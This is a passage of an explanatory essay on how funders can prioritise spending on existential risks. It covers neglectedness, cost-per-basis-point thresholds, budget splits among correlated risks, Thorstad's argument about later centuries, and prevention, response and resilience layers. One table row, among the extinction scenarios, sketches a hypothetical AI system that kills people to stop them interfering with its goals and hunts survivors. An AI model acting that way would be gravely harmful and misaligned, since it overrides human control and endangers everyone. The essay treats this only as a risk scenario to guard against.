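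The careers charity 80,000 Hours sets out one such system in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Even the lowest tractability score implies that doubling the effort would solve 0.01 per cent of the problem, so a hopeless problem could score well if it were huge and only one person worked on it. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. It also treats neglect as a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as caring too little about future generations.

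A problem can also have a minimum useful scale. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) writes that he first saw it as an advantage that nobody was working on certain animal welfare problems, but later realised that whoever started would have to cover the set-up costs. If a monitoring network for risk B needs $5 million before it can detect anything, $1 million by itself achieves nothing. *Against neglectedness* extends this to problems where the work brings no benefit until it is complete, such as developing a vaccine. It argues that every hour of necessary work on these problems is equally valuable and that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

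That would be true if people knew in advance how much work was needed. Usually they don't, so each extra dollar raises the chance that the total will be enough. Cotton-Barratt argued that when the difficulty of a single problem is unknown, the expected benefit of working on it is often also roughly logarithmic. A minimum scale is therefore most damaging when a funder knows roughly what it is and can't reach it, even with partners.

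Early money sometimes attracts more. Donny Feng gives solar power as an example of an S-shaped curve, in which progress starts slowly, accelerates, then levels off. If a $1 million grant to risk B leads other donors to add $4 million, the combined $5 million would remove 0.058 points of risk, about four times what the grant would have removed alone. If the other donors took their $4 million from risk A, however, A would lose 0.009 points of protection, and the net gain would be about 0.050 points. For problems with constant or increasing returns, the philosophers Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder propose replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work changes the value of further work.

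Finally, other people's money may not address the worst outcomes. Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argues that a well-funded problem can contain approaches that hardly anyone supports. For example, risk A's $200 million might include only $5 million for work that could prevent extinction, with the rest addressing milder harms. If doubling that $5 million would still solve 10 per cent of the extinction risk, the next $1 million would remove 0.079 points, nearly six times as much as in risk B, and the ranking would reverse.

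A funder can easily misuse this argument. *ITN 201*, a guide to such calculations, warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when estimating its funding. The other $195 million may have reduced the extinction risk by accident and used up some of the easier approaches. 80,000 Hours handles this by counting only direct spending and then lowering the tractability score.

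How broadly general preparedness is defined affects how well it scores. 80,000 Hours points out that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to score better than a broad one, such as global health, because the broad one includes weaker options. For this reason alone, a funder who compares mask stockpiles with "resilience" will probably favour the masks. She would do better to compare them with a specific measure, such as a food reserve, and add up its benefits across every risk it addresses.

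### Counterfactual impact

A contribution's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid for the same project a month later, a grant achieves little beyond freeing that foundation's money for something else.

Much research would eventually happen anyway, so an early grant often produces a result sooner rather than one that would never have existed. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and a new safeguard would halve that. Getting the safeguard two years sooner removes about 0.1 percentage points of risk. A funder who assumed that nobody else would ever develop it, and counted its benefits over 50 years, would credit the grant with about 2.4 points. Getting a safeguard sooner is most valuable when the existential risk is near.

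Counterfactual impact can also give several people full credit for the same result. If a project needs both its funders, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without her, and their claims add up to two projects. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors might have joined, so each funder here would get half the credit. The calculation requires knowing what every combination of contributors would have achieved, which nobody knows for existential risk. As a rough substitute, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, suggests reducing an estimate of impact in proportion to the number of people or steps that the result needs.

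### A minimum standard for grants

Even with a ranking of risks, funders need a standard for judging whether a particular grant is good enough to make. Sempere (2026) reviewed ten ways of setting one in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the charity evaluator SoGive had commissioned a few years earlier. He rejected randomised trials and Shapley values as impossible, since nobody can rerun history, and thought useful natural experiments unlikely. He also rejected scoring checklists, because a project with twice the score may not be twice as valuable, and was wary of copying other funders, who may be copying one another. He accepted expert intuition in moderation, and gave a "maybe" to direct estimates of risk reduction and to asking people how much they value projects relative to one another.

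He recommended estimating intermediate results, such as quality-adjusted research papers, and setting thresholds that make a decision obvious. He proposed three thresholds, each expressed as the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point).

| Threshold | Basis | Median cost per basis point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | All the money available for existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion), divided by all the risk (7 to 30%) | $4.2 million | Fund enthusiastically if cheaper |
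| AI safety benchmark | The past cost of the AI safety community, divided by the risk it may have removed (0.01 to 2%) | $26.7 million | Fund if cheaper |
| Maximum | 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to remove a 100% risk | $3.2 billion | Reject if dearer |

In the worked example, reducing risk B costs about $0.7 million per basis point, which easily meets the ambitious standard, while reducing risk A costs $4.6 million, which just misses it. If doubling resources solved 1 per cent of each problem instead of 10, the costs would rise to $7 million and $46 million. B would then meet the benchmark but not the ambitious standard, and A would meet neither. The thresholds are useful for rejecting very poor projects and recognising excellent ones, but the result for projects in between can depend on the funder's guess about tractability.

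The benchmark is the weakest of the three. Sempere's range for it is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The mean is about $94 billion, far above the maximum threshold, because the model includes some cases in which the community achieved almost nothing. SoGive suspected that several of his inputs were wrong, including the size of the community and how much risk it had removed. Sempere also notes that AI safety work may have done harm by drawing ambitious developers to the technology.

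The ambitious threshold depends on how much money is available. If donors had ten times as much and the risk stayed the same, they could afford to pay ten times as much for each basis point of risk reduced. The wealth now expected from AI companies could therefore justify funding many projects that did not meet the old threshold.

Some much higher figures are useful for a different purpose. Sempere cites an interview in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point. A donor can use that estimate to choose between existential risk and global health, but it is not a sensible price to pay when there are cheaper ways to reduce existential risk. Sempere compares it to headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to him but cost less than $500.

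### Is AI safety still neglected?

EA Forum users were already debating this question in March 2022. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI are on track to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the whole field grew at that rate, returns were logarithmic and nothing else changed, an extra dollar in 2026 would achieve about a sixth of what it did in 2024. AI could still be the best choice, but only if it had been more than six times as good as the alternatives in 2024, or if the alternatives had also become more crowded.

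Opportunities for useful work may well have grown too, since they can appear as fast as new money. Cotton-Barratt observed that more work in a field often increases the number of questions people are trying to answer. Each new generation of AI models also brings behaviour that nobody could have studied before. *Against neglectedness* adds that early groundwork can raise the value of later work by showing which problems are worth solving. But to keep the value of a dollar constant after a sixfold rise in funding, importance multiplied by tractability would also have to rise sixfold, and no one has measured whether it has. A funder could look for signs by checking whether the weakest projects she supports this year are as good as the weakest she supported two years ago.

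The answer may also differ for money and people. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* proposed measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. If progress is proportional to the logarithm of that quantity, the value of an extra worker depends only on the number of existing workers. A sixfold rise in funding with no new staff would cut the value of an extra dollar by five sixths and leave the value of an extra researcher unchanged. This fits Coefficient's complaint about a shortage of people. AI safety could have become much less neglected for donors while remaining nearly as neglected as before for researchers.

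### Choosing a research topic

A researcher can apply the same three factors to research topics, using the number of publications as a rough measure of neglect. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, searched a large database in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped the documents by the number of shared references and removed irrelevant groups, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest topic, and climate change was a close second.

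Nuclear war had no cluster of its own, even though scientists have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. This suggests that few people study nuclear war specifically as a possible cause of extinction or permanent collapse. It doesn't show how many people study nuclear war overall, because the search found only documents that used one of the two phrases, and many specialists in nuclear strategy or atmospheric science have no reason to use either. Papers on nuclear winter may also have ended up in the cluster on food security.

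A crowded field can contain a neglected question, as climate change research does. Jehn and colleagues found only two documents in the climate cluster that explored what an existential risk from climate change would be. One defined it partly by whether people's survival and basic needs were under threat, and the other by temperature, classing warming above 5 °C as beyond catastrophic. A third careful paper would add more to that question than another general paper would add to climate science.

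The cluster on global resilience and food security, the closest to systemic preparedness, began only in 2015, and a small group of authors wrote most of it. A newcomer would increase the effort there by a large percentage and could also check conclusions that few outsiders have examined. Several of those authors and Jehn work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, so the review is not entirely independent of the work it describes.

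Neglect can also change quickly. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers moved to pandemics because of Covid-19. Someone choosing a topic for the next five years should therefore consider which topics other researchers are likely to move to, as well as where they work now. 80,000 Hours says that academics are most likely to neglect new fields and questions that fall between two disciplines.

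How many people would survive a nuclear winter is a promising research question by these standards. It is important because an answer could help settle the sevenfold disagreement between superforecasters and experts about nuclear extinction. It is likely to be neglected because it falls between climate science, agriculture and economics, and it is tractable because researchers can start from existing climate and crop models.

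Effective Thesis' *Prioritising existential and catastrophic risk reduction*, a guide for students, lists several open questions in economics. One is how to divide money between preventing catastrophes and limiting their consequences. Another is how to divide it among correlated risks, which matters because preventing one extinction event is worth less if another is likely to follow.

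## Dividing a budget among several risks

Humanity gets through a century only if it avoids every existential catastrophe. If the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each. Ord's estimates imply a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe and a 97 per cent chance of avoiding one from engineered pathogens. The chance of avoiding both is therefore 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3 per cent.

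Most charitable work is simpler because the benefits of separate projects add up. Malaria nets protect children in one village whether or not anyone buys nets for the next. But protection against a pandemic is worth little if an AI catastrophe kills everyone a few years later.

### The best allocation when returns are linear

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several risks to maximise the chance of surviving them all. They describe each risk by its baseline survival probability (the chance of surviving it with no further spending) and its addressability (how much a given sum raises that chance). They assume that returns are linear, so the last million dollars spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it as much as the first, and that the budget is too small to eliminate any risk.

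Under these assumptions, the next dollar does the most good when spent on the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to addressability. The chance of surviving all the risks is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so the value of an improvement depends on its proportional size rather than on percentage points. Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 per cent to 9 brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6 per cent (9% × 40%), while raising the 40 per cent to 80 brings it to only 3.2 per cent (4% × 80%).

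Elga and colleagues call the ratio "complacency" because a risk with a high value needs less attention. The ratio is also the amount of money that would double the chance of survival if returns stayed linear up to that amount. The table applies their rule to three invented risks and a budget of $100 million.

| | Risk X | Risk Y | Risk Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival now | 60% | 50% | 90% |
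| Chance of survival if it gets the whole budget | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Ratio | $200 million | $250 million | $1,800 million |
| Best allocation | $75 million | $25 million | nothing |

The money goes to X first. Each million spent there raises X's ratio by a million, so after $50 million X has caught up with Y. The remaining $50 million goes equally to both, which keeps their ratios level. For any number of risks, the amount for each funded risk is:

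budget / number of funded risks + (average ratio of the funded risks − this risk's ratio)

To find which risks to fund, the funder starts with the risk that has the lowest ratio and adds others in increasing order of ratio, as long as the formula gives the newest one a positive amount. A budget of $50 million or less would go entirely to X.

The best allocation raises the chance of surviving all three risks from 27 per cent to 40.8 per cent. Putting the whole budget into X gives 40.5 per cent, but splitting it equally gives only 36.4 per cent.

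### How people actually divide the money

Elga and colleagues tested whether people make such choices well. They asked 2,072 Americans from an online research panel to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk and dividing its $100 million budget among three risks. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that likelihood.

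The participants sensibly gave more to risks that responded well to money, but they spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which for three risks runs from 0, when one risk gets everything, to about 1.10, when all three get equal shares. In the first experiment, with 783 participants, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of this gap could come from averaging if the researchers used the mean allocation for each problem, as they did in other parts of the analysis, because the mean is split between two risks even when each person backs only one.

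Participants also gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple formula that gave survival probability and addressability separate weights. Participants put about four fifths as much weight on addressability as the best allocations required, but only about a quarter as much on survival probability.

A second experiment reworded the problems. One group of 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another 492 also saw the number by which full funding would multiply that chance, which would be 1.5 for risk X above and 1.4 for risk Y. This multiplier ranks risks exactly as the ratio does, so these participants could see which risk came first without calculating anything. But the correlation between their allocations and the best ones was 0.52, the same as in the other group and lower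 than the 0.74 in the first experiment. The multiplier may have confused people, since 59 per cent of those who saw it failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

Elga and colleagues conclude that funders should avoid comparing projects one at a time. They suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated effect on the overall risk. A committee choosing between a 40.8 per cent and a 36.4 per cent chance of survival would not need to understand the ratio. This is sensible advice, but they did not test it, and someone still has to make the estimates.

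They also acknowledge that policymakers might do better than lay people, and that linear returns are unrealistic in most situations. Their problems also often involved enormous risks. In one, the three disasters had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, which left less than a 0.1 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

Some evidence suggests that people also misjudge smaller risks. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent risk of losing their whole bonus and being unable to earn more. They could pay to halve the risk in the current round, as many times as they liked. They spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones, and went "extinct" more often than they would have with the best strategy. But they faced one risk at a time, so the experiment did not test how they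 would divide a budget among several.

### When each risk is small

When the risks are as small as Ord estimates, the multiplication makes little difference. Cutting the AI risk from 10 to 9 per cent raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.97 points, from 87.3 to 88.27 per cent. Cutting the pathogen risk from 3 to 2 per cent raises it by 0.90 points, so a one-point cut in the AI risk is worth about 8 per cent more than a one-point cut in the pathogen risk. With the superforecasters' estimates of 0.38 and 0.01 per cent, the difference would be less than 0.5 per cent.

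A reader on the EA Forum objected to the study, arguing that if no risk is above 10 per cent, a funder can just add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed. He calculated that a small improvement to a 90 per cent chance of survival is worth 10 per cent more than the same improvement to a 99 per cent chance. If the lower chance were 80 per cent, the difference would be about 24 per cent. A funder's estimate of what a one-point cut costs could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the interaction between risks matters only to someone who thinks at least one risk is very large.

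### How the return curve decides between concentrating and splitting

The shape of the returns matters far more. Suppose first that returns are linear and that $1 billion removes one percentage point from either the AI risk or the pathogen risk. The first $7 billion should go to cutting the AI risk to 3 per cent, and any further money should be split equally. But if removing a point of pathogen risk cost 10 per cent less, a funder should spend $2.7 billion eliminating that risk before spending anything on the AI risk. Linear returns therefore favour concentrating on one risk, and a small error in the estimated costs can lead a funder to spend everything on the wrong one.

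Now suppose that each $1 billion halves whichever risk it goes to. The first billion cuts the AI risk from 10 to 5 per cent, the next from 5 to 2.5, and so on. The same sum always removes the same fraction of a risk, so it removes more points from the larger one. All the money should go to AI until its risk has fallen to 3 per cent, which takes:

log₂(10/3) ≈ 1.74 halvings, or $1.74 billion

After that the two risks are equal and the rest should be split evenly.

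Logarithmic returns lead to a third pattern. The value of the next dollar spent on a risk is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent on it. That value is equal for the two risks when spending is proportional to their sizes, a ratio of 10 to 3, or about 77% to 23%. This split is best for any budget over which returns remain logarithmic, ignoring the small effect of multiplication.

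| Total spending | Linear returns (AI : pathogens) | Each $1 billion halves a risk | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 : 0 | 100 : 0 | 77 : 23 |
| $3 billion | 100 : 0 | 79 : 21 | 77 : 23 |
| $10 billion | 85 : 15 | 59 : 41 | 77 : 23 |

Logarithmic returns always favour splitting the budget because the first dollars spent on any risk would achieve an enormous amount. That can't be literally true, so the curve is useful only for fields that already have some funding. The 77 to 23 split also depends on the two risks being equally tractable. If doubling the pathogen budget solved twice as large a share of the pathogen problem as doubling the AI budget solved of the AI problem, the best split would be 62.5 to 37.5.

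Coefficient Giving divided its 2025 commitments to AI and biosecurity about 84 to 16. Under logarithmic returns and equal tractability, Ord's estimates imply a split of 77 to 23 and the superforecasters' imply 97 to 3, so the actual split is between them. This is only a rough check, because other funders also spend on these risks.

### Small donors and large funders

The best split applies to everyone's combined spending, so a donor needs to start from what others already give. Suppose the world spends $900 million on AI risk and $100 million on pathogens, and returns are logarithmic. The next dollar then achieves 2.7 times as much on pathogens. A donor with $1 million should give all of it to pathogen work, because such a small sum hardly changes the value of the next dollar.

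A funder with $500 million can't do the same. Once pathogen spending reached $270 million, further money would achieve as much on AI. The funder would do best to give about $246 million to pathogens and $254 million to AI. A thousand donors with $1 million each would face the same problem if they all followed the advice for a single small donor. They need to know each other's plans or give through a shared fund.

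When prevention takes up a large share of a whole economy, a project that is worthwhile alone may not be worthwhile alongside another. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two future disasters, each of which would halve what people can consume. Society would give up as much as 40 per cent of its consumption to prevent one of them. If preventing each costs 35 per cent, society should prevent only one, though preventing both is still better than preventing neither. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts them more.

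Martin and Pindyck also show that it can be wrong to deal with the worst disaster first and then consider the rest. In another of their examples, with three disasters, the best policy is to prevent the two lesser ones and accept the worst. These results matter to governments planning very large programmes but have little bearing on philanthropy, since even $40 billion a year is well under a tenth of one per cent of world output.

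The same example shows how recoverable disasters differ from extinction. If only one disaster threatened, society would pay up to 33 per cent to prevent it. A second threat raises this to 40 per cent, because people expect to be poorer and value what they have left more highly. With extinction, a second risk lowers the amount society would pay to remove the first, because it makes it less likely that anyone will be alive to benefit.

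### When risks share a cause

None of the splits so far allows for risks that have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a war between great powers. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent if there is a war and 7.5 per cent if there isn't, perhaps because governments at war deploy systems they haven't tested. The figures for pathogens are 11 and 1 per cent. Overall, the two risks are still 10 and 3 per cent, and if nothing else connects them, the chance of avoiding both is 87.5 per cent, almost the same as before.

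The best use of money could instead be reducing the chance of war. Halving that chance would raise the chance of avoiding both catastrophes to about 89.5 per cent. This gain of two percentage points is about twice the gain from cutting either risk by one point. A funder who compared only AI projects with pathogen projects would miss this option, and one who counted only the effect of peace work on AI risk would undervalue it. Martin and Pindyck similarly allow for related disasters, noting that work to prevent nuclear terrorism might also help prevent bioterrorism.

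Overlap can also make a project less valuable than it looks. If engineered pathogens would cause a catastrophe only in a world where AI was going to cause one anyway, removing the pathogen risk would save nobody in the long run.

### Thorstad's argument about later centuries

The value of surviving this century also depends on the chance of surviving later ones. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this point in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to challenge the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He begins with a model in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction. In this model, the expected future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

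Now suppose a project halves the risk for this century only. If the risk is 20 per cent, the project adds 10 points to the chance of survival, and reaching the end of the century is worth five centuries, counting the one just completed. The project is worth 10% × 5, or half a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, the project adds one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the project is again worth half a century. A higher risk leaves more to remove but makes survival less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly.

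A project that removes a fixed number of percentage points from the risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a point is worth 100 times more when the risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent. On this model, a very high existential risk is a reason to spend more on reducing it only if projects also remove more points for the same money, though people who believe the risk is very high often treat that as reason enough.

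*High risk, low reward* also tests more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the square of time, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is still worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value does not grow, even a project that cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would be worth just over half as much as the present century.

The model also affects how to divide money among risks. Suppose Ord's estimates of a 10 per cent risk from AI and a 3 per cent risk from engineered pathogens applied to every century. The table shows the value of removing the pathogen risk, depending on what happens to the AI risk.

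| | AI risk stays at 10% a century | AI risk falls to 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen risk removed for this century only | 0.21 centuries | 0.97 centuries |
| Pathogen risk removed permanently | 2.1 centuries | 968 centuries |

Nobody knows how to remove a risk permanently, so 968 is an extreme case. But the pattern matters because each lasting reduction makes the others more valuable. Permanently solving a smaller risk achieves little while a large one remains, but becomes enormously valuable once the large one is under control. A funder who wants lasting safety therefore has reason to consider whether others are making progress on the remaining risks.

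### The "time of perils" reply

The usual reply is the "time of perils" view, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular. On this view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but if it survives this period, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there. Survival now would then lead to a very long future.

Thorstad accepts that this could make reducing risk astronomically valuable again, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The table gives his values, in centuries, for cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century.

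| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares the situation to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do everything she can to survive it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has. Similarly, if humanity faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century, it would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50.

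The dispute is therefore about whether risk will fall soon and far enough. *High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect this and finds all of them weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained in much detail how wisdom would reduce risk so sharply. Leopold Aschenbrenner used an economic model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who think the risk is high worry about new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they don't now. Finally, settlements on other planets could protect against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile AI system or a pathogen that travellers could carry with them.

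*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) argues that a system of world government, if one emerged, would substantially reduce the risk of extinction, including the risk from new technologies. How much that helps depends on how likely such a system is. Many people who work on AI risk expect that AI systems that reliably do what people intend could control all the other dangers. Thorstad's paper does not address that possibility.

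Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* breaks the AI version of the argument into 18 premises. For example, AI would have to be able to solve the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely, and the long future that followed would have to be good. Rethink Priorities does not give each premise a probability but thinks it reasonable to have low confidence in the whole argument. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 15 per cent chance. At 75 per cent each, it would have about half of one per cent. Given those premise probabilities, the conclusion is probably more likely than these figures suggest, because the premises support one another to some extent and some may not be needed.

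Even a small chance could be enough, however. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger will stay at 20 per cent for two centuries and then fall to 0.01 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent for ever. The first possibility contributes 1.6 centuries to the expected value of a 10 per cent cut, while the second contributes only 0.1. Rethink Priorities points out that anyone who relies on this must be comfortable basing funding decisions on unlikely possibilities. A funder who gives less weight to small probabilities could reasonably refuse to do so.

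*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, offers another reply, which is that even a constant risk may be far lower than he supposes, and that uncertainty about the rate gives the lower estimates more weight. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1 per cent a year. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high, which implies a rate of at most 0.01 per cent. If 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent. A constant rate of 0.017 per cent a year would give the same chance. That is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, because humanity would almost certainly not last 10,000 years at Stern's rate. This reply works well against a confident forecast of permanent danger, but it doesn't help someone who is sure that the present risk is high and has no reason to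 expect it to fall.

### Lasting and temporary reductions

These views lead to different priorities. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, cutting it by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth 0.1 centuries if the cut lasts one century and 0.56 if it is permanent. A funder who expects permanent danger should therefore prefer lasting improvements, such as a treaty or a durable institution, to a safeguard that must be replaced as technology changes. If the risk instead falls to 0.1 per cent after two centuries, the same cut is worth 16 centuries if it covers only the first century and 32 if it covers both. The temporary safeguard then provides half the benefit, so it is the better purchase if it costs less than half as much.

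The value of a project also depends on how long it takes to work. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat the risk of extinction as a reason to value the future less. People can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children who will benefit from what they leave behind, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely have less incentive to invest in preventing it. This argument is most convincing for projects that take a long time to work. If a safeguard will take 50 years to build, the chance that anyone will be alive to use it is 60 per cent if the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, and 95 per cent if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The argument is less convincing for a safeguard that works immediately, since in Thorstad's simple model halving this century's risk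 is worth the same however high the risk is.

Some projects may be worth funding on any of these views. Thorstad allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and his argument does not apply to those efforts. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of imminent extinction by one basis point would save 800,000 lives in expectation. That is about $5 a life at Sempere's ambitious threshold of $4.2 million per basis point, and about $33 at his AI safety benchmark of $26.7 million. The true costs could be many times higher, and some of the risk may come after most of these people have died of other causes. Even so, a funder who finds a project near those prices does not need to estimate how long humanity will last to justify funding it.

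## Prevention, response and resilience: where to stop a catastrophe

A funder who has chosen a risk must still choose at which stage to stop it. For an engineered virus, she could fund work to prevent its release, to contain the first outbreak, or to help some people survive if it spreads everywhere. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a model for comparing these options that divides humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction.

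### Why proportional changes matter

A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so the probability of extinction is:

p = c × g × e

- c is the probability that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins.
- g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has begun.
- e is the probability that it causes extinction, given that it has become global.

Suppose that, for some risk, c is 20 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 2 per cent. The chance of extinction is then 0.2 per cent. The table shows how far that chance falls when one layer improves.

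| Layer | Chance that it fails | Fall in the total if that chance halves | Fall in the total if that chance drops by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention (c) | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Response (g) | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Resilience (e) | 2% | 50% | 50% |

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total risk. A cut of one percentage point lowers the total ten times as much in the resilience layer as in prevention, because it removes half of e but only a twentieth of c. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which probability they can halve most often for their money. They add that a probability close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve, so money tends to achieve more in a layer that already has some chance of working.

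This rule is useful even when the estimates are unreliable. Nobody knows e for any existential risk to within a factor of ten, but a funder comparing layers only needs to know how much it would cost to halve the probability at each one. Comparing one risk with another does require the actual probabilities.

### When it pays to fund every layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to put substantial money into all three layers, but only if the total budget is fairly large. They reason that returns diminish within each layer, so the next improvement in one eventually costs as much as the first in another.

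Suppose the first halving costs $10 million for resilience, $20 million for response and $40 million for prevention, and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the last. A funder with $10 million should spend it all on resilience. With $50 million, she should fund two halvings in resilience and one in response. The next halving then costs $40 million in every layer, so prevention becomes as good a purchase as the other two. At $170 million, the best split is $70 million for resilience, $60 million for response and $40 million for prevention.

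Like the advice on dividing money among risks, this advice applies to everyone's combined spending, so a small donor should look for the layer where halving the risk again would cost the least.

The model leaves out how one layer affects another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of pandemic travel restrictions, which slow the spread of disease but may also slow research on a treatment. They also leave open whether it would be better to reduce risk factors, such as wars, that weaken all three layers at once.

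### Do earlier layers deserve more because people need them more often?

Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, objects that the earlier layers are used more often and so deserve more money. In the example above, the world always relies on prevention but needs response in only one case in five and resilience in one in ten.

If the aim is only to prevent extinction, the formula already accounts for how rarely the resilience layer is used. The layer comes into use 10 per cent of the time, but halving e still halves the chance of extinction, because extinction happens only if that layer fails.

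The objection is much stronger for a funder who cares about all deaths. Suppose a catastrophe kills 10 million people if response contains it, 2 billion if it becomes global, and all 8 billion if it causes extinction.

| | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.2% | 213 million |
| Halve c | 0.1% | 106.5 million |
| Halve g | 0.1% | 107.5 million |
| Halve e | 0.1% | 207 million |

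Halving c or g saves almost 18 times as many lives as halving e. If all three cost the same, someone who counts every death equally should choose prevention or response, as Grilo suggests, and a government with voters to protect probably should too. This reason for preferring prevention or response doesn't apply to someone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse than a war with survivors.

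Some work in the resilience layer also saves lives in disasters that humanity would survive anyway. If a food programme in this example halved e and also prevented 30 per cent of the deaths in a global catastrophe, it would save about 65 million lives instead of 6 million. Prevention would still save more lives, but less than twice as many.

### How different risks get through

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each risk three times, by how it gets past each layer. The table gives four of their examples.

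| Scenario | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it could cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | Naturally | The first damage is already global | Dust stops crops from growing |
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | Malice | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere |
| False alarm leads to nuclear war | Accident | A few people can set off enormous damage | Nuclear winter stops crops from growing |
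| AI system kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Nobody foresees it | A single technical advance makes it powerful | It deliberately seeks out survivors |

Asteroids are the clearest case for skipping a layer, in this case response. Governments can search for asteroids and deflect them, and they can secure food production in case one hits. But if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 100 per cent and very hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore put the money into prevention and resilience. They count advance work to limit the damage as part of response, so they are mainly rejecting plans that begin after the impact.

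### Engineered pandemics

A pandemic gives people much more time to respond, because it starts small. If infections double every four days, a monitoring system that detects the outbreak 12 days sooner lets health workers begin with an eighth as many cases. The advantage is smaller for a pathogen with a long incubation period, because it can spread widely before anyone looks ill.

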